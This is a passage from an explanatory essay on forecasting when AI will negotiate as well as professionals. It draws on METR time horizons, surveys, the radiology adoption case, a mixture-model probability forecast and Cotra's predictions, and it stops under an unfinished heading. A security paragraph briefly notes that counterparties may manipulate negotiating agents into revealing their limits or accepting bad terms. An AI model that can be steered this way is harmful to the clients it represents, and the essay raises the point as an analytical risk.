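On 8 May, less than three weeks later, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. With almost eight months left in the year, that was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to those of the other two groups. This was partly bad luck, since a big release came right after the forecasts, and a single model's horizon is a rough measurement. But for any of the three forecasts to be right, progress would have had to nearly stop for the rest of 2026.

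The longer-term forecasts look even more cautious. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which at the slow doubling time of 196 days would take nine months and end in early 2027. The experts' forecasts also imply an oddly sudden slowdown. They expected the horizon to more than double in the last eight months of 2026, then take another three or four years to more than double again. They might have had good reasons to expect this, such as the limits on spending discussed earlier, or they may have been unwilling to give a date that sounded too soon.

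These forecasts are about software benchmarks, where progress has been unusually fast. They don't show that experts' predicted dates are equally late for work that has no automatic scoring, and the dates predicted in 2016 for laundry and games were too early.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The superforecasters' date for an eight-hour horizon was two years earlier than the experts', although the experts presumably knew more about AI. If the trend holds, both dates will be too late, but the superforecasters' will be closer. One question isn't enough to tell which group forecasts better, and there is no reason to think the same group would be more accurate about negotiation.

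According to Portfolio, the public predicted slower progress than the institute's experts in 71% of forecasts. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the panel's first results, writes that the heads of leading AI companies predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, much sooner than the median expert does. These leaders have seen unreleased systems, but such predictions also help them raise money.

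Forecasts can differ more within a group than between groups. The most optimistic quarter of experts forecast that AI-discovered drugs would make up at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter forecast 10% or less. With forecasts this far apart, the median is not a view that most experts share.

Even a carefully run panel's results can be misread. The institute asked its experts to guess what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed "rapidly". The average guess was 23%. Its report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger repeated that claim. The two can be very different, because an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario may think there is almost no chance that it will be the majority view. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal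 Expert AI Panel*, the institute corrected the wording after a critic known as titotal pointed out the problem.

### Using a survey date for one task

A survey median deserves the most weight when nobody has measured the task directly. At the test level of negotiation, researchers have already had GPT-5 bargain with trained students, so a survey about what AI might do there would add very little. No comparable experiments exist at the professional level, so a good survey would be useful.

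Suppose researchers ran a survey and found an even chance that AI could negotiate supply contracts as well as the median professional ten years from now. A forecaster would first check whether the survey used fixed-year questions, fixed-probability questions or both. In the 2023 question about all tasks, the combined answer was 24 years, which is 1.4 times the fixed-probability answer (17) and 0.7 times the fixed-year answer (34). If the same ratios held for negotiation, a ten-year median would become about seven years if it came only from fixed-year questions, and 14 if it came only from fixed-probability questions. This correction is rough and based on a single question, but it is better than ignoring the difference.

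When the 2016 experts gave AI an even chance of doing a task within ten years, they typically gave it a 10% chance within five years and a 90% chance within 15 or 20. AI did six of the 20 tasks rated between 10% and 49%, when about four were expected, so a forecaster might raise the chance of success within five years from 10% to perhaps 15% or 20%. The 2016 errors are a reason to forecast an earlier date for negotiation by typed message, but not for negotiation in person, especially if the AI needs a physical body.

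The ten years also run from the day people answered. AI Impacts published its December 2024 answers 21 months later, after several generations of models had come out. The date should move earlier if those models have improved at bargaining faster than respondents would have expected, and later if they have barely improved. The survey's date is also only for when a leading lab could do it if it tried. For the professional-level question, a lab has to try and someone has to pay for a large trial, so its date should be at least a year or two later.

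## From doing the task to taking over the work

A forecaster can correctly predict when AI will be able to do a task and still be wrong about what happens to the people who do it for a living. The best-documented example is radiology, where doctors interpret X-rays and other scans.

### Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better than humans within five years, or ten at most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that two other leading AI researchers shared the stage and nobody objected.

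Gans separates Hinton's prediction about a capability from his advice about an occupation. Radiologists spend five or six years in residency, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have finished around 2022 and then worked for decades. Telling that doctor to choose another field makes sense only if hospitals stop needing radiologists soon after machines get better at reading scans. In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI.

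### What the machines achieved

The prediction about capability partly came true, and early. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a 2017 model, detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,357 AI medical devices, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

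But most of these models look for one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. Accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose images the developers didn't use. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

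Good test results had already misled people once. In the 1990s, doctors who used an earlier kind of software to read mammograms did better in trials than doctors who didn't. Researchers then examined 430,000 mammograms from ordinary clinics. The clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but didn't find more cancer. Doctors may have relied on the software too much, treating a scan as clean when it flagged nothing.

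### What happened to the radiologists

The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in the decade after Hinton's prediction. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places. The Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to the British magazine Prospect.

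Commentators often explain this by saying that radiologists do much more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing other work. This explanation has limits, since the study left out radiologists who read scans from home all day. Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026) also reports that half of US radiologists did no interventional work (procedures guided by imaging) in 2023, up from a third in 2008.

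Even if the 36% is right, the jobs survived mainly because doctors still read the scans. Their other duties can't explain why employment grew. If AI had taken over all the reading, each scan would have needed 36% less of a radiologist's time, and the number of scans would have had to rise by 56% to keep the same number of radiologists busy. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by only 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so radiologists would have had about a fifth less work.

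Rules and insurance help keep doctors reading scans. The FDA requires a doctor to read the scan unless the developer has shown that its software can safely work alone, which includes refusing images it can't handle. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programmes, pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, because one fault could harm many patients. Making a model more accurate doesn't automatically remove any of these obstacles.

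Demand grew too, partly because scans became faster and cheaper. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists got through more scans, but doctors also ordered many more. The supply of radiologists grew slowly. The company Marit Health says in a blog post that US radiology training places grew by 33% between 2010 and 2025, while places in all specialties grew by 69%. High pay may therefore reflect a shortage of radiologists more than any weakness of AI.

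Some hospital managers think that the rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* argues that AI isn't ready. If Katz is right, the employment figures are weak evidence of what AI can do, but they still show that an occupation can grow for ten years while machines improve at its best-known task.

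Entry-level jobs around radiology could change first. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, suggests that AI may be absorbing the routine work beginners used to learn from, although he gives no figures. He also describes a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco area, but technologists operate the scanners, whereas Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

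In content moderation, by contrast, Mousa reports that machines make 94% of decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. A wrongly deleted post usually does little harm, and no insurer or licensing board has to approve the decision. In these respects, a small packaging order is more like content moderation, while a merger is more like a diagnosis.

### From good bargaining to a binding deal

A company that wants AI to conclude negotiations on its own has to solve several problems that don't arise in a classroom exercise.

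A negotiator needs legal authority to commit the client. Under French law, Clubic explains, one person can authorise another to act in their name within set terms, but an AI agent is not a person, so this law doesn't fit it well. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". That seems too sweeping for large companies, since Walmart's system already settles terms with suppliers, and a company can state in its supply contracts that it will honour whatever its software agrees to. Someone who sends an agent to haggle with strangers has no such contract.

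**Liability.** When an AI agent signs a bad deal, the client, the developer or the firm that set up the system has to bear the loss. The maker of IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, compensates clinics for the software's errors if they have followed the instructions. A seller of negotiating software could similarly cover deals that break the client's price limits. Covering a mediocre deal would be harder, because nobody can prove what a better negotiator would have got.

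Rare disasters can outweigh an agent's usual savings. Suppose an agent saves $300 on each renewal, but one deal in 1,000 goes badly wrong and costs $100,000. The average loss is $100 per deal, so the company still gains $200. If one deal in 200 goes wrong, the average loss is $500 and the company loses $200 per deal, even though the agent bargains just as well the rest of the time.

An agent negotiating for a client needs private context, such as what the client would give up, and the client may not have shared it. The agent can ask, but if it asks on every deal, the client is still doing part of the negotiating. According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers have suggested testing whether an agent has understood its client, along with a certificate like the licences human brokers need.

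**Security.** The other side may try to manipulate the agent into revealing its limits or accepting bad terms. People can be tricked too, but a company may run thousands of copies of one agent, and a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest. Insurers have the same worry about radiology software. An agent that distrusts everything would be safer but would miss good deals, so developers have to find a level of suspicion that still lets it trade.

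AI can negotiate in writing at little cost, which makes it attractive for deals too small to justify a person's time. If a purchasing manager would need five hours at $80 an hour to save $300 on a renewal, the company will keep the old terms. An AI agent that negotiates the renewal for a few dollars is doing work that nobody was doing, so no one loses a job. Having a person approve each deal may also be cheap. A 15-minute check would cost $20 at that rate, and a cautious company might keep paying for it for years after it stopped needing people to negotiate.

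### Whether people will deal with a machine

The other side also has to be willing to negotiate with an AI. The strongest evidence that people may be unwilling comes from *Machines vs. Humans*, by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019). They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial-services company to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. When customers weren't told that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them at the start of the call reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. If 20 in every 100 customers would otherwise have bought, a fall of that size would leave about four.

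The chatbots were just as competent in both cases, so the difference came from how customers reacted. Customers were curt with a caller they knew was a machine, and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker when disclosure came later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before. Late disclosure wouldn't help with the professional-level question, because there the other side has to know from the start.

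A sales call is also easy to refuse. The customer didn't ask for it and loses little by hanging up, whereas a supplier that refuses to talk to a large buyer's agent could lose the contract. A company renewing supply contracts would therefore probably see a much smaller drop than 80%, but the result is more worrying for agents that approach strangers.

Seven years later, *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) found much smaller differences. In the study, 3,514 people in eleven European countries read a scripted phone call about an unpaid bill, with either a human or an AI assistant, and rated it from 1 to 5.

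| Rating | Human assistant | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4.33 | 4.24 |
| Willingness to return a favour | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Trust in the information | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| Empathy | 4.08 | 3.97 |
| Efficiency | 4.28 | 4.37 |
| Feeling judged | 2.40 | 2.09 |

All of these differences except the one for trust were statistically significant. The largest was that people felt less judged by the AI, which could be an advantage in negotiations they find embarrassing, such as asking for more time to pay.

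The survey can't show that the effect of disclosure has disappeared. Participants read about a debtor and paid nothing themselves, and both scripts ended with an agreed payment plan. The human script also had longer waits, so the speaker wasn't the only difference between the two calls. Two of the three researchers work for a debt-collection company. In the Chinese field experiment, which measured repayments, borrowers who first heard from an AI still repaid less a year later.

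Other recent evidence is less favourable to AI than the survey. Goetze and colleagues cite a 2025 study of online shopping in which people trusted human messages more than those written with AI's help. They also cite research showing that people are less likely to return a favour to a machine. The weaker effect among experienced customers in 2019 suggests that people may well be getting used to AI. To find out, someone would have to repeat the 2019 experiment with a current model and real purchases.

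### What companies already delegate

Walmart's replenishment system remains the clearest example of full delegation, since Maersk still has an expert approve each deal. Both accounts come from Revilla and Saenz, academics who have less reason than a vendor to exaggerate. BCG's finding that most technology purchasing stays under human control is also fairly credible, since consultants who sell AI projects would rather report the opposite. Both sources are better evidence of actual use than Icertis' survey of executives' expectations.

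These examples show that companies delegate this work to software, but not that the software gets better terms than a human buyer would. Companies often measure savings against last year's price, which credits the software with any fall in the market price. A company could test whether the software does better by randomly assigning its suppliers to the software or to a human buyer, then comparing the terms a year later.

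AI developers are preparing for agents that bargain on behalf of individuals. In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which summarises the article, Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers represent their clients while still reaching fair outcomes. It is considering how often an agent should check with its user, and whether to use a digitally signed document that sets out the user's instructions and the agent's rules. Realtid compares this document to a power of attorney. The Russian news site The Insider lists refunds and employment terms among the possible uses for such agents.

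The report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. The report shows that a leading developer takes the legal questions seriously, but not that anyone is using such agents widely yet. In Anthropic's office experiment, 46% of the employees said they would pay for an agent like theirs, so there may be a market for them. But people who work for an AI company are probably keener on such agents than most.

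### Decades or years

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products that use it, their early adoption, and the slower adaptation of organisations around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. In his historical example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the factory around electric power, which took decades.

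Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that AI helps or harms people only once it is deployed. They think this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. The radiology case supports their view, since accurate software didn't change who could sign a diagnosis.

Others expect AI to spread much faster. The essay *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence inside its laboratory without having to wait for ordinary businesses to adopt each new product. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, though she accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical.

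The early figures on generative AI cited by Narayanan and Kapoor can support both sides. About 40% of American adults had used it, and it had spread faster than personal computers did, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People can try a chatbot in minutes without buying a machine, so a large number of users doesn't mean that AI has changed much of their work.

Negotiating agents have some advantages over earlier tools. They can work through the email and contract systems companies already have, and an improved model can replace the old one everywhere within days. A company that gets better prices also puts pressure on its rivals to copy it. These advantages matter most when the company can decide alone, as with small orders. When insurers, courts or a cautious counterpart also have to agree, better software helps less, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view is more persuasive.

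### Adding the delay to a forecast

A forecaster can get from a capability date to an adoption date by estimating the delay between them. The mammogram software is one comparison. The FDA approved it in 1998, Medicare began paying doctors extra to use it in 2001, and by 2010 it was helping to read about 74% of mammograms. That took 12 years, even though Medicare paid extra for it and a doctor still read every image. Modern AI has followed a similar path, with an estimated 48% of radiologists using some form of it by 2024, seven years after CheXNet. The delay should be shorter for buying packaging, since no regulator has to approve the software.

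The delay is uncertain, so the forecast should give probabilities for it too. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks AI will reach the required standard in 2027, 2029 or 2032, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. They give a 60% chance that most large companies will delegate the work two years later and a 40% chance that this will take eight years. Multiplying the chances gives a probability for each combination of year and delay.

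| AI reaches the standard | Two-year delay (60%) | Eight-year delay (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 (25%) | 2029: 15% | 2035: 10% |
| 2029 (50%) | 2031: 30% | 2037: 20% |
| 2032 (25%) | 2034: 15% | 2040: 10% |

The chance of delegation by the end of 2031 is 15% plus 30%, or 45%. It passes 50% only in 2034, when it reaches 60%. Adding the most likely delay to the most likely capability date gives 2031, which is three years too early because it ignores the substantial chance of a long delay.

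The calculation assumes the same delay whenever the capability arrives. If it arrives later, lawyers and insurers will have had more time to prepare, so the delay may be shorter. Companies may also start delegating before AI matches a professional, as Walmart did with small orders, which could make the delay negative for that kind of work. But some organisations may never delegate. If the forecaster gives that a 10% chance, every probability in the table falls by a tenth, and the chance by the end of 2031 becomes about 40%.

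## Combining the evidence into probabilities and dates

The evidence so far points to very different dates for AI reaching the professional level of negotiation. The software trend suggests a few years at most, researchers have put the hardest tasks for AI decades away, and a sceptic can add that AI has not managed it yet. A forecaster has to combine this evidence into one probability for each year.

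### Laplace's rule

The crudest forecast uses only the time people have spent trying without success. Laplace's rule of succession turns that time into a probability. If all you know about the sun is that it has risen on each of the past *n* days, the rule gives a chance of *1/(n + 2)* that it won't rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that the sun has the same unknown chance of not rising each day, and that every value of that chance was equally likely before the first day.

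Historians usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 researchers had worked for 70 years without matching people at everything. Laplace's rule of succession gives them a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4%, of succeeding in 2027. Their chance of succeeding within ten years is 12%, and within 71 years it is 50%.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson finds the rule too optimistic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Applied in 1956, with *n* = 0, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%, although nothing about the world has changed. Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a figure taken from comparable research goals. His central choice is 1 in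 300, so the chance after *n* failed years is *1/(300 + n)*, or about 0.3% for 2027.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting from 2017, the year of Lewis and colleagues' bargaining program, there have been nine years without success at the professional level, so the rule gives 1/11, or 9%. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* warns that the rule does especially badly in this situation, when people have been watching for only a short time but had reason to expect a long wait.

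A worse fault is that the rule ignores measurable progress. In 1990, after 34 years of failure, it gave a 2.8% chance of success in the next year. That chance has since halved, while AI has gone from being unable to hold a conversation to negotiating better than MBA students. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a shorter essay by Davidson, objects that technology improves, so one year of trying is not like another. Davidson agrees that his method is of little use where a rate of progress can be extrapolated, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Laplace's rule is better suited to estimating how long Christianity will last, because the religion's age is most of the evidence we have.

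### A forecast for the professional level

Negotiation falls between these cases. Researchers have measured progress in software and in classroom exercises, but nobody knows whether either predicts results against working professionals. A forecaster can therefore use what statisticians call a mixture, which means assigning a probability to each of several scenarios, estimating the chance of success in each, and taking the weighted average.

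The event is AI reaching the professional level, whether or not a trial has shown it yet. The first year is 2027. Every number in the table is an assumption.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of success each year |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress continues | 55% | 30% |
| Slow | 40% | 6% |
| Never | 5% | 0% |

The 30% comes from the software trend. On real work at OpenAI, AI had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes in October 2026. If professional bargaining requires the same reliability over an eight-hour day, AI is 4.9 doublings away, or 20 months at four months per doubling. If the yearly chance is constant and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after *m* years, the yearly chance is *1 − 0.5^(1/m)*, which is 34% for 20 months. So 30% is slightly more cautious than the trend, though the eight-hour requirement is a guess.

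The forecaster gets the 6% from the invented survey discussed earlier, which gave an even chance of success in ten years. Adding the year that "feasible" allows makes the median 11 years, or a chance of about 6% a year. The record of past forecasts gives a similar base rate. About six and a half years after the 2016 survey, Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of 32 narrow tasks, a rate of between 5% and 6% a year for each task still undone.

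Davidson put the probability that AGI is impossible at 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his most cautious one. Negotiation is a single task, and AI has already done well at parts of it, so a 5% chance that AI never takes it over seems reasonable.

The split between "recent progress continues" and "slow" is the hardest to justify. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models in METR's November update finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. That favours the faster scenario. But the same update shows that the models are weak at judgement, and Naam gives evidence that real work lags behind benchmarks. Both findings favour the slower scenario.

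The chance of success within *n* years is then:

*P(n) = 0.55 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) + 0.40 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ)*

The probability that AI will have succeeded after four years is 76% if recent progress continues and 22% if progress is slow. Weighting these by 0.55 and 0.40 gives 0.42 + 0.09, or about 51%.

| By the end of | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 19% |
| 2028 | 33% |
| 2029 | 43% |
| 2030 | 51% |
| 2031 | 56% |
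| 2036 | 72% |
| 2046 | 83% |

The figure for 2027 is probably too high, because a constant yearly chance allows for immediate success even if current systems are plainly not ready. Davidson admits the same fault in his own framework.

The 51% also does not apply to the professional-level question set out earlier, which requires results published by the end of 2030 from a trial that follows each deal for a year. If such a trial takes two years from start to publication, AI has to be good enough by the end of 2028, and the chance falls to 33%, provided that somebody pays for the trial.

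### Which assumption matters most

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and recalculates the forecast. When the weight on "never" changes in this table, the other two weights keep their ratio.

| Change | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | First year above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 72% | 2030 |
| Weights of 35% on recent progress, 60% on slow | 45% | 62% | 2033 |
| Weights of 75% on recent progress, 20% on slow | 68% | 82% | 2029 |
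| Yearly chance of 15% if recent progress continues | 41% | 63% | 2033 |
| Yearly chance of 45% if recent progress continues | 63% | 73% | 2029 |
| Yearly chance of 3% if progress is slow | 51% | 64% | 2031 |
| Yearly chance of 12% if progress is slow | 65% | 82% | 2030 |
| Weight of 1% on never | 59% | 75% | 2030 |
| Weight of 20% on never | 47% | 61% | 2032 |

Over these ranges, the split between the two kinds of progress changes the answer most at both dates. The yearly chance in the faster scenario matters almost as much in 2031 but much less in 2036, because by then AI would very probably have succeeded in that scenario anyway.

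Quadrupling the weight on "never" delays the 50% date by only two years. For anyone planning the next five years, whether the software trend also holds for bargaining matters more than whether AI could ever negotiate like a professional, though people argue most heatedly about the latter.

A single figure without this kind of table conceals a lot. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, but inputs he considered plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. (He made it in 2021, deliberately ignoring everything AI could already do, so it is not a current forecast.)

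### What five years of failure would mean

Suppose AI still can't match the median professional at the end of 2031. To update, the forecaster multiplies each scenario's weight by the chance of five failures in a row under that scenario, then divides each product by the sum of the products.

| Scenario | Old weight | Chance of five failures | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent progress continues | 0.55 | 0.168 | 0.092 | 21% |
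| Slow | 0.40 | 0.734 | 0.294 | 67% |
| Never | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 11% |

After five years of failure, the weight on "never" roughly doubles, but most of the weight lost by "recent progress continues" goes to "slow". Five years of failure are also likely if progress is slow, so they do little to distinguish slow progress from impossibility. "Never" would outweigh "slow" only after 34 years of failure, in 2060.

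The failures should still lower the chance of success in the next five years to 36%, from 56% at the start.

AI's failure to take over a task by a given date looks like proof that it never will mainly to people who have left out the slow scenario. If "recent progress continues" and "never" were the only scenarios, in the same ratio as before, "never" would start at 8% and rise to 35% after five years without success. Someone who was promised AI negotiators by 2031 and didn't get them might well reason this way, but the failure would be far stronger evidence against the promised date than against AI ever doing the job.

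Long failure is strong evidence of impossibility only if you had good reason to expect early success. Davidson found the same pattern over a much longer period. If you start with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, 64 years of failure raise it to only between 21% and 29%, using the chances of first-year success that Davidson found plausible. They raise it to 67% if you thought in 1956 that AGI had a one in ten chance of arriving in the first year.

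Forecasters can use measurements of progress to update the weights well before five years have passed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30%, after seeing agents complete very large software tasks. He also warned that his guesses were unstable. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to choose in advance what will trigger such a reassessment. For negotiation, a forecaster might decide now to move 15 points of weight from "slow" to "recent progress continues" if a new model clearly beats experienced buyers who have practised against AI, or 15 points the other way if two new generations of models bring no improvement.

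### Counting the same evidence twice

A survey that agrees with a trend is not independent confirmation of it, because forecasters read each other's work. Some forecasts, such as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), draw directly on METR's trend. After METR's November report on Anthropic, many people moved to earlier dates at once, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent approaches, and take their common shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal.

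Treating overlapping evidence as independent can make a forecast too confident. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds, and the trend and a survey would each double the odds of success on their own. If they are independent, the odds become four to one, or 80%. If the survey's respondents took their date from the trend, the survey adds nothing, and the odds are two to one, or 67%. Most cases fall somewhere in between. Three equally good forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 provide only about as much information as 1.25 independent ones.

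In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt makes a similar complaint about the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario. He accepts that averaging several people's guesses is better than picking one at random, but says the guesses may all be wrong in the same direction.

Whether a survey gives separate support for a trend depends partly on what respondents had seen when they answered. Researchers in the December 2024 survey had all seen ChatGPT, but they could not have seen METR's horizon chart, which came out the following March. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was asked directly about METR's horizons in April 2026, so its answers shouldn't count as separate support for the trend in those horizons.

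### Medians, pauses and wars

In the mixture above, the median date for AI to negotiate like a professional is 2030, but there is a 49% chance that it will take longer. The probability passes 20% in 2028 and 80% only in 2043, so "AI will negotiate like a professional by 2030" is a bad summary. A purchasing director who treated 2030 as a deadline could be caught unprepared two years early or wait another decade, and the forecast would not have been wrong in either case.

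Forecasts can also go wrong when a technology is possible but something stops people from building it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found, with little confidence, that algorithms, computing power and data would not be major bottlenecks at Anthropic over the next 12 months. That finding did not cover a company's decision to stop. Lotz reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns.

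A six-week delay is about a third of a doubling time, so it hardly affects a forecast for 2030. Smaller research projects also continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Anthropic said it might extend the delay, and its chief executive wants a federal law that would let a regulator block the release of dangerous models. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips could have a larger effect than a longer delay or such a law.

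The simplest way to include such events is to add another scenario. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a law or a war immediately stops all progress for three years. If that happens, only one year of progress fits in before the end of 2030, so the chance of success by then is 19% instead of 51%. The overall chance is 0.8 × 51% plus 0.2 × 19%, or about 45%, and the 50% date moves from 2030 to 2031. A forecaster can instead leave such events out, but should then say that the forecast assumes no major interruption.

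### A list of forecasts that can be checked

On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. They are a good model because she gave each one a probability or a range, and a deadline of 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December. For each of five activities, she also described an easier and a harder task. She was about 80% confident that AI would be able to do the easier one, and equally confident that it would still be unable to do the harder one.

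| Activity | Expected by the end of 2026 | Not expected |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Win at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game, about as often as a top player |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Organise a wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry |
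| Game design | Write a passable two-hour story game | Write an excellent ten-hour text adventure |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Write a paper from scratch that a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish |

The pairs show where she thought the limit of AI's ability would be, which is more informative than one prediction about "logistics". Planning the wedding comes closest to negotiation, since the AI would have to go back and forth with caterers and photographers. She also expected to be wrong about one task in each column. If exactly four of the five predictions in a column come true, that column's Brier score will be 0.16.

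As of early December 2026, the deadline has not passed, so a task can be settled only if AI has already done it. The mathematics tasks are the easiest to assess. Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test saturated in September, so AI can very probably solve the olympiad problem. She is probably already wrong about the research paper. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs, though a strict judge would want to know what journal referees think and how much people helped.

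The other eight are harder to settle because there are no standard tests for things like birthday parties. Cotra falls back on the judgement of friends who understand AI well, which is honest but would not satisfy the clairvoyance test. What counts as an excellent text adventure, for example, is partly a matter of her taste.

She gave lower probabilities to more extreme events: 10% for nearly full automation of AI research, 5% for AI that beats the top human expert in every field, 2.5% for AI that could survive without people and 0.5% for an irreversible loss of control. She defined nearly full automation as the leading company being able to dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. None of the four events appears to have happened. Infobae reports that METR was told Anthropic's research still advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous work.

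Her January forecast of METR's 50% time horizon had a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By 5 March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* raised the guess to over 100 hours. If the working week Faisal reports means about 40 hours, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then, but it suggests that a forecaster can overreact to one impressive model.

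Cotra also publicly scored her forecasts for 2025. She had slightly overestimated AI's benchmark performance and greatly underestimated the leading AI companies' annualised revenue, predicting $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

Lunt's sceptical list for the end of 2027 also has a date, but most of its entries have no probabilities, and some, such as the prediction that language models will still be "very stupid", could never be settled. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date at all, although its author thought the prediction only about 6% likely. He wished Anthropic had defined it better and added predictions for the years before, so that people could tell early whether it was on course.

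## What the claim "AI will never do this" asserts

"AI will never negotiate as well as a professional" is a forecast without a date. It covers every system that anyone will ever build, by any method, so one success would refute it. Failures are evidence for it (in the mixture forecast, five years of them roughly doubled the weight on "never"), but no number of them can prove it, because the next system might succeed.

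The opposite claim, that AI will do the task some day, has the reverse problem. One success would confirm it, but an enthusiast can answer any failure by saying that nobody has built the right system yet. Sceptics are right to complain about such promises. Adding a date would make both kinds of claim testable.

Even a success refutes a denial only if people agree on what the denial meant, and "never" can mean at least five things.

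| What "never" can mean | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The task contradicts itself | A proof from the definition of the task | One success, which would expose a mistake in the proof |
| Physics or the amount of computing rules it out | A limit that stops machines but not brains | One working system, at any price |
| Present methods can't do it | A weakness that more data, training and computing power don't remove | One success with present methods |
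| Nobody will ever want it or allow it | Reasons to expect today's costs, laws and tastes to last | One organisation that hands the work over |
| It wouldn't be the same task if a machine did it | A reason why it matters who does it | Nothing that a machine does |

### What each meaning has to prove

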